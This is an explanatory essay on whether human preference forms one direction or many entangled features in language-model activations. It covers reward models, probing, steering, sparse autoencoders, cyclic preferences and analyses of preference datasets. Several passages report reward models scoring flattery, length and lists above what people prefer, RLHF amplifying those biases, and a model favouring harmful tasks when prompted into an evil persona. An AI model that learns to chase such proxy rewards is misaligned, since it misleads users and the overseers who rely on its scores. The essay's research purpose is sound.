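# Is human preference one direction in a language model's activations, or many entangled features?

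## Activations, directions and preference data

Chatbots built on large language models get much of their manner from human comparisons. People read two replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and developers then train the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. A model represents text only as lists of numbers, so if it holds anything like the verdict "this reply is better", that verdict has a numerical form. Researchers disagree about what that form is. It might be a single quantity that the model computes and uses wherever quality matters, or a weighted sum of many separate properties with no single quantity behind it.

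Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. One reply is just "About 70 °C," which is correct. The other thanks the asker for a lovely question, correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature in thin air, gives a figure of 80 °C, which is ten degrees too high, and wishes them a good expedition. Some people would prefer the first reply and some the second. To predict which, a model has to represent the error, the friendliness, the explanation and probably the length, and weigh them against each other. The open question is whether it does this along one internal "goodness" direction or keeps the features separate and combines them only at the very end.

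### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, which is a list of d numbers, where d is 2,048 in Google's Gemma-2B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define this state as the token's initial vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added to it so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while feed-forward blocks process each token separately and contain the units that interpretability researchers call neurons. Studies of preference usually look at the last token of a reply, because by then the model has processed the whole reply.

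The d numbers are the coordinates of a point in activation space. A direction is a vector w in that space, and projecting a hidden state h onto it gives one number (taking w to have length one):

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

If w were the direction for warmth, the friendly Everest reply would give a high number and the curt one a low number.

The idea that meaningful properties have such directions is the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, popularised it in the form "features correspond to directions in activation space", where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers using the phrase up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They found that a large share of these papers assume the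 hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false, because language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restates the theory to allow for such features. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute.

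Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a small network that other researchers had trained on move lists from Othello games. A linear readout of its activations was only 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate when the pieces were labelled "mine" or "yours" instead. Only the definition of the feature had changed. This is a concern for anyone looking for a preference direction, because "helpful", "high quality" and "what this annotator liked" are also different definitions.

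A text has far more than 4,096 properties worth tracking, which raises the question of where they all fit. Elhage and colleagues' answer is superposition. Only d directions in a d-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but a vastly larger number can be almost perpendicular, and a network can use those. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activation as a sum

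h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where z_i is the strength of feature i in the text and a_i is the vector that represents it. They prove that if at most k features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features and read each one back, approximately, with a linear projection. So the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The price is interference: a projection meant for one feature picks up a little of the others.

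In a two-dimensional example, let correctness lie along (1, 0) and warmth along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting a state onto the correctness direction gives its correctness plus 0.6 of its warmth, so the friendly, wrong Everest reply looks more correct than it is. Projecting onto (1, −0.75) instead removes the warmth term, because the dot product of that vector with the warmth direction is zero. Garg and colleagues use "cat" and "happy" to make the same point, that the direction representing a feature can differ from the one that reads it best. With two features in two dimensions, a projection that removes the overlap exists whenever the two directions differ. With more features than dimensions, no set of projections can cancel every overlap. Features are entangled when nobody can read or change them separately. Overlapping directions are one cause, and correlations in the data are the other. If warm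 replies in a dataset are nearly always correct, the dataset gives no way to distinguish warmth from correctness.

In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how much superposition real networks contain. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the apparently tangled neurons of an early image model, and that most neurons in current models are understandable one by one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees about the neurons but still expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater. Most work on preference directions uses the residual stream,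 so if Linsefors is right, understandable neurons would do little to remove the interference problem there.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A preference dataset starts with prompts and pairs of replies, usually written by a language model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic procedure, in which raters see the prompt with both replies and pick one or, in some set-ups, declare a tie. Developers can gather the comparisons once and reuse them, or keep collecting new ones as the model changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that good data is slow and expensive to collect at scale either way. The label contains little information. For the Everest pair it is one bit, which doesn't show whether the rater liked the tone or missed the error.

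To turn these bits into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply to a prompt a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability. The formula uses one score per reply, so if a rater gives more weight to accuracy one day and to charm the next, it can represent that change only as noise.

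A reward model is a language model that outputs this score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe the standard construction. The developer removes the part of the network that predicts the next token and puts in its place a scalar head, which turns the final hidden state into one number. In the simplest case the head is a single weight vector w, the readout, and r = w·h. Training minimises, over all labelled pairs,

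loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training pushes the scores of chosen replies above those of rejected ones. The readout is a direction in activation space by construction, so this does not show that the network has a single feature for quality. Some newer "generative" reward models instead write a critique first and then derive a score from it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers both this kind and the scalar kind.

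The finished reward model stands in for the annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow requests, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then have the language model produce replies and adjust it to make highly scored replies more likely. As of 2026, RLHF is one of several stages in training a chatbot, but it is still the stage that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to write down. If the reward model overvalues charm, this stage will train the chatbot to be charming.

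### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a linear model fit to the activations of a frozen network to predict a label, such as "true" or "false". One simple method finds a direction by subtracting the average activation for one class from the average for the other. A better classifier also accounts for how widely activations vary within each class, which changes the direction. A successful probe shows that the label can be predicted from the activations, but not that the network uses that information. Lee and colleagues treat whether a network forms a representation and whether it uses that representation as separate claims that need separate evidence.

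Steering tests whether a model uses a direction, by adding it to the hidden state while the model runs and observing how the output changes. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged a model's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and found that all three averages pointed to the same words, among them "unthinkable" and "enormous". The activations shared a large offset from zero, which hid the differences between genres. Once they subtracted the mean over ordinary text, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "magical". A direction that works well as a probe is also not necessarily a good steering vector. In three models, Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between the scatter-corrected classifier and the plain difference of averages, keeping the disturbance to unrelated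 text fixed. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was nearer the plain difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Ablation, by contrast, removes something. To ablate a direction v of length one, the experimenter replaces the state h with h − (v·h)v, which has no component along v. To ablate neurons, experimenters usually set them to zero. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a test in which Curt Tigges and coauthors kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per token in the active parts of a model and zeroed the rest. The prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. If a behaviour survives an ablation, either it did not depend on the missing part or the network could produce the same result another way.

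Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels for individual properties. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply PCA to the differences between the hidden states of chosen and rejected replies, and treat every component as a candidate reward. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so they have to try it in both directions. A component with large variance is also not necessarily relevant to preference, which they acknowledge by calling the link between PCA and reward training approximate.

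A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the encoding and decoding steps are

z = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

where E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset and TopK sets all but the K largest entries to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ. Each column of D is a dictionary direction, and the matching entry of z is its strength in the text at hand. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers their settings give 65,536 dictionary items, of which at most 192 are active at a time. The hope is that each item corresponds to one intelligible feature. It is only partly borne out: *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points to growing evidence that SAEs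 often do worse than simple linear methods.

### Whose preference?

Researchers use these tools to study three different things they call preference: the replies annotators choose, the scores a reward model gives, and the options a language model itself picks.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) study the choices a model makes between tasks, not annotators' opinions of replies. They show the model two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000 and let it choose which to carry out. They then assign each task a utility, fitted to best account for the choices, and train a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations.

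Reward models can favor replies that people don't, even though they are trained on human labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting replies to exaggerate a single property (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and asking three people to judge each of 100 pairs per property. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated property correlated at −0.12 with the human choice and at +0.36 with the reward model's. The team built these pairs to expose such biases, so 39.4% is not an estimate of disagreement on ordinary replies, but the results show that people can mildly dislike a direction that raises the reward score. Part of the cause is in the training labels. When only one of two replies in the training data used a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the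 time, and a reward model can turn a tendency like that into a rule. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the bias further. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew toward longer replies in the original comparisons.

Human labels also differ from a model's own choices. A model may carry detailed information about what people like, as it does about chess openings, without that information determining what it does. Its choices also change with the prompt, whereas an annotator's label on a finished pair does not. When Gemma-3-27B played its default assistant character, the probe of Gilg and colleagues scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones. When they prompted the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher.

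### The rival answers

On the one-direction view, a model has a general axis of approval, and correctness, warmth and other qualities affect its verdict by moving its activations along that axis. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the clearest case for this view. It derives an axis from a model's value judgments and finds that this axis aligns almost perfectly with a separately derived axis for true and false statements. If judgments of value and truth share an axis, judgments about which reply is better could plausibly use it too. The view is also simple, because one quantity could serve many kinds of judgment.

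The bundle view holds that correctness and warmth each have their own direction, and that "better" is defined only by the weights that combine them. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model of this form, whose score is a weighted sum of SAE features, including one for calculation and programming and one for ethical considerations. The bundle view fits the fact that people disagree about trade-offs, since two users could share every feature but weight them differently.

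An intermediate answer is that preference has one dominant shared axis alongside other features. Luo and colleagues found that their largest component was the most accurate overall, while others did better on particular attributes such as humour. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports something similar for valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of what a text describes. A direction derived from nine short emotional stories closely matched a behavioural reference in seven of 14 language models, but other directions also carried sentiment.

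Entanglement makes the three answers hard to tell apart. *Value Entanglement* (2026) documents models that mix up moral, grammatical and economic good. Valence and economic ratings correlated significantly in only 8 of the 19 models that entangled moral with economic value, so a general response to pleasantness is unlikely to explain all of the mixing. A strong common axis could therefore be a real feature or several features that the model mixes together. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter has to change one property of a reply at a time. For example, they could correct 80 to 70 in the friendly Everest reply without changing any other word, then return to the original and make it even friendlier without correcting the figure. Both edits may raise the score, but they would move the model's state along the same axis if preference is one direction, and along different axes if it is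 a bundle of features.

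## Why a single score does not show that there is a single feature

A reward model's readout is a direction by construction, so Luo and colleagues are correct that preference "can be interpreted as a direction in the d-dimensional space". The same would be true of a reward model trained on random preference labels.

### One direction, many weights

If the hidden state h is a sum of feature directions a_i with strengths z_i, as in superposition, the score is a sum too:

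r = w·h = z₁(w·a₁) + z₂(w·a₂) + … + z_m(w·a_m)

Each w·a_i is a fixed number, the weight of feature i in the score. Projecting onto one direction therefore gives the same function as summing the weighted features, so no number of scores can show which description fits the network better.

The two directions used earlier are a₁ = (1, 0) for correctness and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for warmth. With the readout w = (1, 0.5), correctness has weight 1 and warmth has weight 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. A reply with correctness 2 and warmth 0 therefore gets the same score, 2, as a reply with correctness 0 and warmth 2, although their hidden states, (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6), are far apart. Calling w the network's "quality direction" would be misleading, because the network has no feature for quality, only the two features and a head that adds them.

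Any direction assigns a weight to each feature, but when there are more features than dimensions, some sets of weights can't be produced by any direction. Suppose the same network also represents length, along a₃ = (0, 1). Because a₂ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₃, the weight on warmth must be 0.6 times the weight on correctness plus 0.8 times the weight on length. If training sets the weight on correctness to 1 and the weight on length to −1, the weight on warmth will be −0.2, whether or not the raters like warm replies.

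Splitting w into parts also doesn't show whether preference is one feature or many. Luo and colleagues write any preference as a weighted sum of principal components, but any other complete set of perpendicular directions, even a random one, can also express any w. A name like "humour" is justified only if the component predicts something else, such as which of two replies is funnier.

For the one-direction view to be true, the network must compute the combined quantity and use it, in the same proportions, wherever quality matters. The algebra does not show this. In the example, correctness and warmth would have to count equally whether the model is choosing between replies, grading an essay or revising its own draft. On the bundle view, the weights could differ between these uses. Experiments can distinguish the two views, but reward scores alone cannot.

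This argument applies only to reward models with a scalar head. A generative reward model has no readout vector that defines its preference. The critique it writes is an unreliable account of what produced the verdict, even though it may look like a list of weighted attributes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with human-written ones and found that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique.

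### What the tests can and cannot show

Changing a model's choices by steering along a direction does not show that the direction is a single feature. In the example, adding w to the hidden state raises both features by 0.625, because 0.625a₁ + 0.625a₂ = (1, 0.5), and the score goes up by 1.25. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks by adding their preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. As they moved from strong negative to strong positive steering, the chance that the model chose the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the direction is sufficient to control the choice, but a bundle of features would give the same result.

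A push that does not change the score is more informative. In the example, adding (1, −2) to the state raises correctness by 2.5 and lowers warmth by 2.5, and the two changes cancel in the score. If such a push changes the model's other judgments about the reply's quality, those judgments do not depend on the score's direction alone.

Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary. For the reward model, the result is known in advance, because removing w from the final state makes every score zero. If a language model's choice collapses after the ablation, the choice depended on the removed direction, but that direction may have contained parts of several features. For example, the correct but cold reply has features (2, 0), and removing w leaves (1, −1), which lowers both features by one unit.

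Testing a probe on unseen topics is a check against shortcuts. A probe trained on questions about chemistry and cooking may have learned only which topics come with good replies. Gilg and colleagues sorted their tasks into 14 topics and tested the probe on topics left out of its training. The correlation between its predictions and the model's utilities fell only from 0.867 to 0.834 in Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.943 to 0.872 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe also did better than one trained on a separate text encoder, which represents what a task is about but not how the model under study evaluates it. So the probe probably doesn't rely on topic alone. However, a combination of many features would transfer equally well if their weights were the same in every topic. Failure to transfer would be harder to reconcile with a single direction, provided that the probe had enough training data.

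In repeated removal, the experimenter trains a probe to predict the verdict, projects its direction out of every hidden state, trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until accuracy falls to chance. The number of rounds can differ from the number of features. Suppose correctness and warmth vary independently and by the same amount. In the two-dimensional example, removing w leaves only warmth minus correctness, which is uncorrelated with their sum, so the second probe fails after one round of removal even though there were two features. A single feature can also last for several rounds if each probe slightly misses its direction and leaves some of it behind.

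The result also depends on which direction is removed. If the experimenter removes the direction between the average preferred state and the average rejected state, the two averages become identical. No logistic probe can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, however many features distinguish the two classes. The test measures how much of the verdict a linear model can recover without the removed direction, but not how many features are involved.

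The closest thing to a direct test is to change one attribute at a time, as in the two edits to the Everest reply. One pair of edits is not enough, because changing 80 to 70 also changes whatever the network represents about those digits. An experimenter would have to average the shift in the hidden state over many corrected errors, and separately over many changes in warmth. In the example, the two average shifts would lie along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. This result would be ambiguous, because it fits both two overlapping features and two separate features that each raise a third one for approval.

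The same edits can resolve this if the experimenter measures their effect on several judgments. Correcting an error may make up for a certain loss of warmth when the model chooses between replies. If it makes up for the same loss when the model grades and revises replies, one shared quantity is the simpler explanation. A single quantity cannot account for all three judgments if the amount changes between them. The edits are hard to write because making a reply friendlier usually also makes it longer.

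### Why one large component proves little

Principal component analysis can produce a dominant axis even when the network represents attributes along orthogonal directions. Suppose correctness lies along (1, 0) and warmth along (0, 1), each with variance 1. If their correlation in the dataset is 0.8, the covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so the first component points halfway between the two attributes and accounts for 90% of the variance. If the same network were given a dataset where correctness and warmth were uncorrelated, the eigenvalues would be equal and neither axis would dominate.

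Smaller correlations have a similar effect when there are more attributes. With ten perpendicular attributes that all correlate at 0.3, the first component accounts for 37% of the variance and each of the others for 7%. Good replies tend to be good in several ways at once, so we should expect correlations like these. Overlapping directions can also produce a large first component, even when the attributes are uncorrelated. If two independent attributes of equal variance have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the first component accounts for 80% of the variance. The size of a component is therefore not enough to determine whether the dataset or the network produced it. Repeating the analysis on data where the attributes vary independently would help separate the two.

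There is also a gap between variance and preference. Luo and colleagues argue that training a readout resembles finding a principal component, because for small score differences the two lead to similar equations. The resemblance is weaker than their derivation suggests. Let δ be the state of the chosen reply minus the state of the rejected one. For small scores, the quantity that Bradley–Terry training maximises is approximately

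−log 2 + ½ w·E[δ] − ⅛ E[(w·δ)²]

The middle term pulls w towards the average difference between chosen and rejected replies, while the last term penalises variation along w. Their derivation assumes that the average difference is zero, which removes the only term that rewards moving w in any direction. So their finding that the largest component was also the most accurate overall is an empirical result about their models and data, and may not hold for others.

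### Weights that depend on the prompt

Someone who asks for a boiling point and someone who has just lost a parent want different amounts of warmth. If so, the score has the form

r(x, y) = v₁(x)z₁ + v₂(x)z₂ + … + v_m(x)z_m

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, and the weights v_i change with x. Each prompt still has a perfectly good scalar ranking of replies, but no fixed set of weights works for all prompts.

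A fixed readout can still produce preferences that depend on the prompt. Earlier layers process the prompt, so they can compute "warmth where warmth is wanted" as its own feature, and the last layer can then give that feature a constant weight. Prompt-dependence does rule out a fixed direction over attributes such as warmth and correctness when they are measured the same way for every prompt. An experimenter can test for this dependence by estimating the attribute weights separately for different kinds of prompts.

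Some developers design models to weight preference dimensions differently depending on the prompt. The General Preference Model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has a gate that computes a non-negative scale for each dimension from the prompt alone. ArmoRM, a reward model with named attributes, uses a gate for the same purpose.

A fixed set of weights can still predict preferences well on a narrow range of questions. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored pairs of long answers on nine rubrics and fitted a logistic regression to the score differences, using 5,074 human comparisons from 129 subject areas. The regression predicted people's choices about as well as strong language models acting as judges. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights, while relevance and grammar had negative ones. Few readers prefer irrelevant answers,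 so the negative weights are more likely an artefact, perhaps because the two answers score almost the same on those rubrics or because the rubrics overlap with others. The dataset leaves out requests for personal advice and creative writing, where the weights would be most likely to change.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Cyclic preferences are a more serious problem, because no scalar can represent them, whatever the weights. Suppose a third of raters rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible, even though every rater is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues,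 2025) proves that, barring exact ties, a scalar reward can agree with every majority if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models that score several attributes and then add up the scores still produce one number per reply, so their preferences are transitive. Cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, are therefore evidence against both the single-direction view and the weighted-bundle view in their simple form.

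Bradley–Terry training can also fail when preferences contain no cycle, because it requires the log-odds for A over B and B over C to sum to the log-odds for A over C. In an example from Xing (2026), *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the preferences work out to about 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 88% for B over C. Majorities rank the replies A, B, C, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons puts B first, because B's large win over C raises its score above A's. Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. A 60–40 split can mean that two replies are nearly equal, or that one is much better in a way most raters missed.

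The General Preference Model can represent cycles because it gives each reply a vector instead of a number. In its smallest form the vector has two coordinates, and the log-odds that reply i beats reply j are

s(i, j) = v_i1 v_j2 − v_i2 v_j1

Swapping the two replies reverses the sign of the result. For vectors of length one, the formula gives the sine of the angle from i to j. Three replies spaced 120° apart on a circle therefore each beat the next with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time. If the second coordinate is 1 for every reply, the formula reduces to v_i1 − v_j1, which is the Bradley–Terry model. On cyclic preferences that Zhang and colleagues assembled to test their model, it was almost always right, while Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing.

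A reply on the circle that beats all the others must have them all within 180° on one side of it, and then those others cannot form a cycle. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number is enough for every cycle. So they add an ordinary scalar score to the cyclic term. With Gemma-2B as the base model, this improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 1.23%. This small gain suggests either that ordinary comparisons contain few cycles or that getting them right doesn't raise the benchmark score.

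### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues show that if at least three raters rank replies at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of replies grows. This holds even if some replies are better than others, as long as the differences in merit stay within fixed bounds. The result doesn't show that cycles are common among real raters, because it counts even one cycle among hundreds of replies, and real raters' rankings aren't independent random draws. *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* examined 253 electoral polls in 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a majority cycle in any of them.

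Language models' own choices are less orderly. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. If each item had a single score and the noise were independent, the choices would meet this condition: when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly all cases, the models violated the condition by more than noise would explain, and the inconsistency remained when the wording and order of the question were fixed. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

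A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ordering did. Each ordering could be a different set of weights on the same features, with the model switching between sets from run to run. However, fitting one model's comparisons of US city populations took the equivalent of almost five orderings, even though only one ordering is correct. Some of the fitted orderings must therefore be patterns of error rather than competing values.

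Cycles also appear when language models judge replies, though not necessarily often. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2% for one set of GPT-4o labels. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) finds that removing cycles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most cycles are noise. That is plausible, but removing real cycles would probably also help methods that rely on a consistent ranking.

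The largest source of human judgments of chatbots is Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies a majority cycle there among three early models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, although GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection. Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in 15,001 votes was cyclic, compared with 2.5% expected from noise alone (p = 0.008). Ignoring the cyclic part lost only about 0.001 bits per comparison after a correction for noise. These votes pool many people and prompts, so the cycles could come from the pooling rather than from any one person's judgment.

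Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes. Models that allow cyclic preferences, including a version of the General Preference Model, improved the prediction of held-out votes by at most 0.02%. The scalar score was more noticeably wrong about votes between two versions of the same model, which were 1.37 times as decisive, on the log-odds scale, as the scores implied. People may find it easier to choose between answers that differ in only a few respects. That would fit a judgment made attribute by attribute, but correlated noise would produce the same pattern. Reward models often train on pairs of replies from one language model, so they could have the same problem. In a set of human comparisons of summaries, pairs from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as expected, but the effect was not clear in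 the training portion alone.

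## What people's preference labels measure

From thousands of preference labels, researchers can work out which properties of a reply tend to win, without looking inside any reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven datasets. Most of their results concern five:

- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness
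- LMArena, which contains votes from Chatbot Arena
- PRISM, in which people rated replies from 21 models, often on contentious subjects such as abortion and religion
- Community Alignment, in which people compared four replies that one model had written to reflect different values
- a Reddit dataset that treats upvotes on comments as preferences

They left out questions with objectively correct answers, so the Everest question would not have qualified.

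### Finding the features that win

Movva and colleagues use a separate text model to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its content. They subtract one embedding in each pair from the other and train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when reply A has more of the property and negative when reply B does. These features describe only the replies, whereas other researchers train SAEs on the activations inside reward models.

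A language model proposes a description of each feature from five pairs where the feature is strong. Another model uses that description to judge 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the feature only if the judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When the team used principal components instead, only 4.9 passed, so directions of large variance are often hard to put into words.

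The last step is a logistic regression for each feature j:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

Here z_j is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β_j measures the feature's association with winning for a given difference in length. The table shows how much the predicted win rate changes, in percentage points, when a reply has more of a feature than the other reply.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
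|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly and stays on topic | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
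| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

These are correlations, and some are misleading. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves at the centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the −34 for sustainability. The examples suggest that the topic was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise it even where it is relevant.

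PRISM annotators disliked both firm opinions and replies that declined to give an opinion. If they prefer something in between, no fixed weight on a single "opinionated" feature can represent that preference.

Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the SAE features predict choices. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. They nearly matched the reward model on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but fell well short of it on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789). A classifier that used the full embeddings of HH-RLHF replies scored 0.647, so most of the HH-RLHF gap comes from information missing from the embeddings, and a smaller part comes from reducing them to 32 features.

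The number of features found depends on how finely the replies are divided up, so 32 is not the number of things people care about. On Community Alignment, a dictionary of 32 gave 24 distinct, interpretable features and a dictionary of 128 gave 72, though larger dictionaries didn't improve prediction across the seven datasets. The number also depends on which replies people get to compare. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, but PRISM's replies differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ more in topic and values. The labels can't contain a preference about something that never differs between the replies.

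### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The team compared the datasets directly by having a language model judge the same 12 properties in 10,000 pairs from each. Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised it on LMArena but had the largest negative effect of the 12 properties in PRISM. Reddit users liked replies that stressed harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked them.

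A probe for "human preference" trained on Reddit data could therefore fail on HH-RLHF even if the network represented jokes the same way in both. Developers often mix such datasets, and preferences that are strong but opposite in each may then cancel out.

The features can also help repair data. On LMArena, people tended to vote against refusals even when the other reply was unsafe. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected replies in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its other scores didn't change measurably, which is what one would expect if the labels combine several preferences that can be changed separately.

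### How often annotators agree

Disagreement between annotators limits how well any probe can score, and HH-RLHF is a difficult case. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who introduced the dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not select them for agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons.

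The rate at which annotators agree puts a rough ceiling on how accurately a probe can predict their labels. Suppose a share q of annotators would choose the more popular reply in a pair. Two random annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a perfect predictor of the popular choice matches one annotator's label with probability q. If q is the same for every pair, 63% agreement implies a ceiling of about 75%. If annotators are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, the ceiling is only 63%. The true ceiling could be anywhere between these values, so a probe with 70% accuracy might already be close to it.

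The calculation treats researchers and crowdworkers as interchangeable, which they probably aren't. A model can exceed this ceiling by learning tastes that the crowdworkers share with each other but not with the researchers. Bai and colleagues' preference models did agree with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample.

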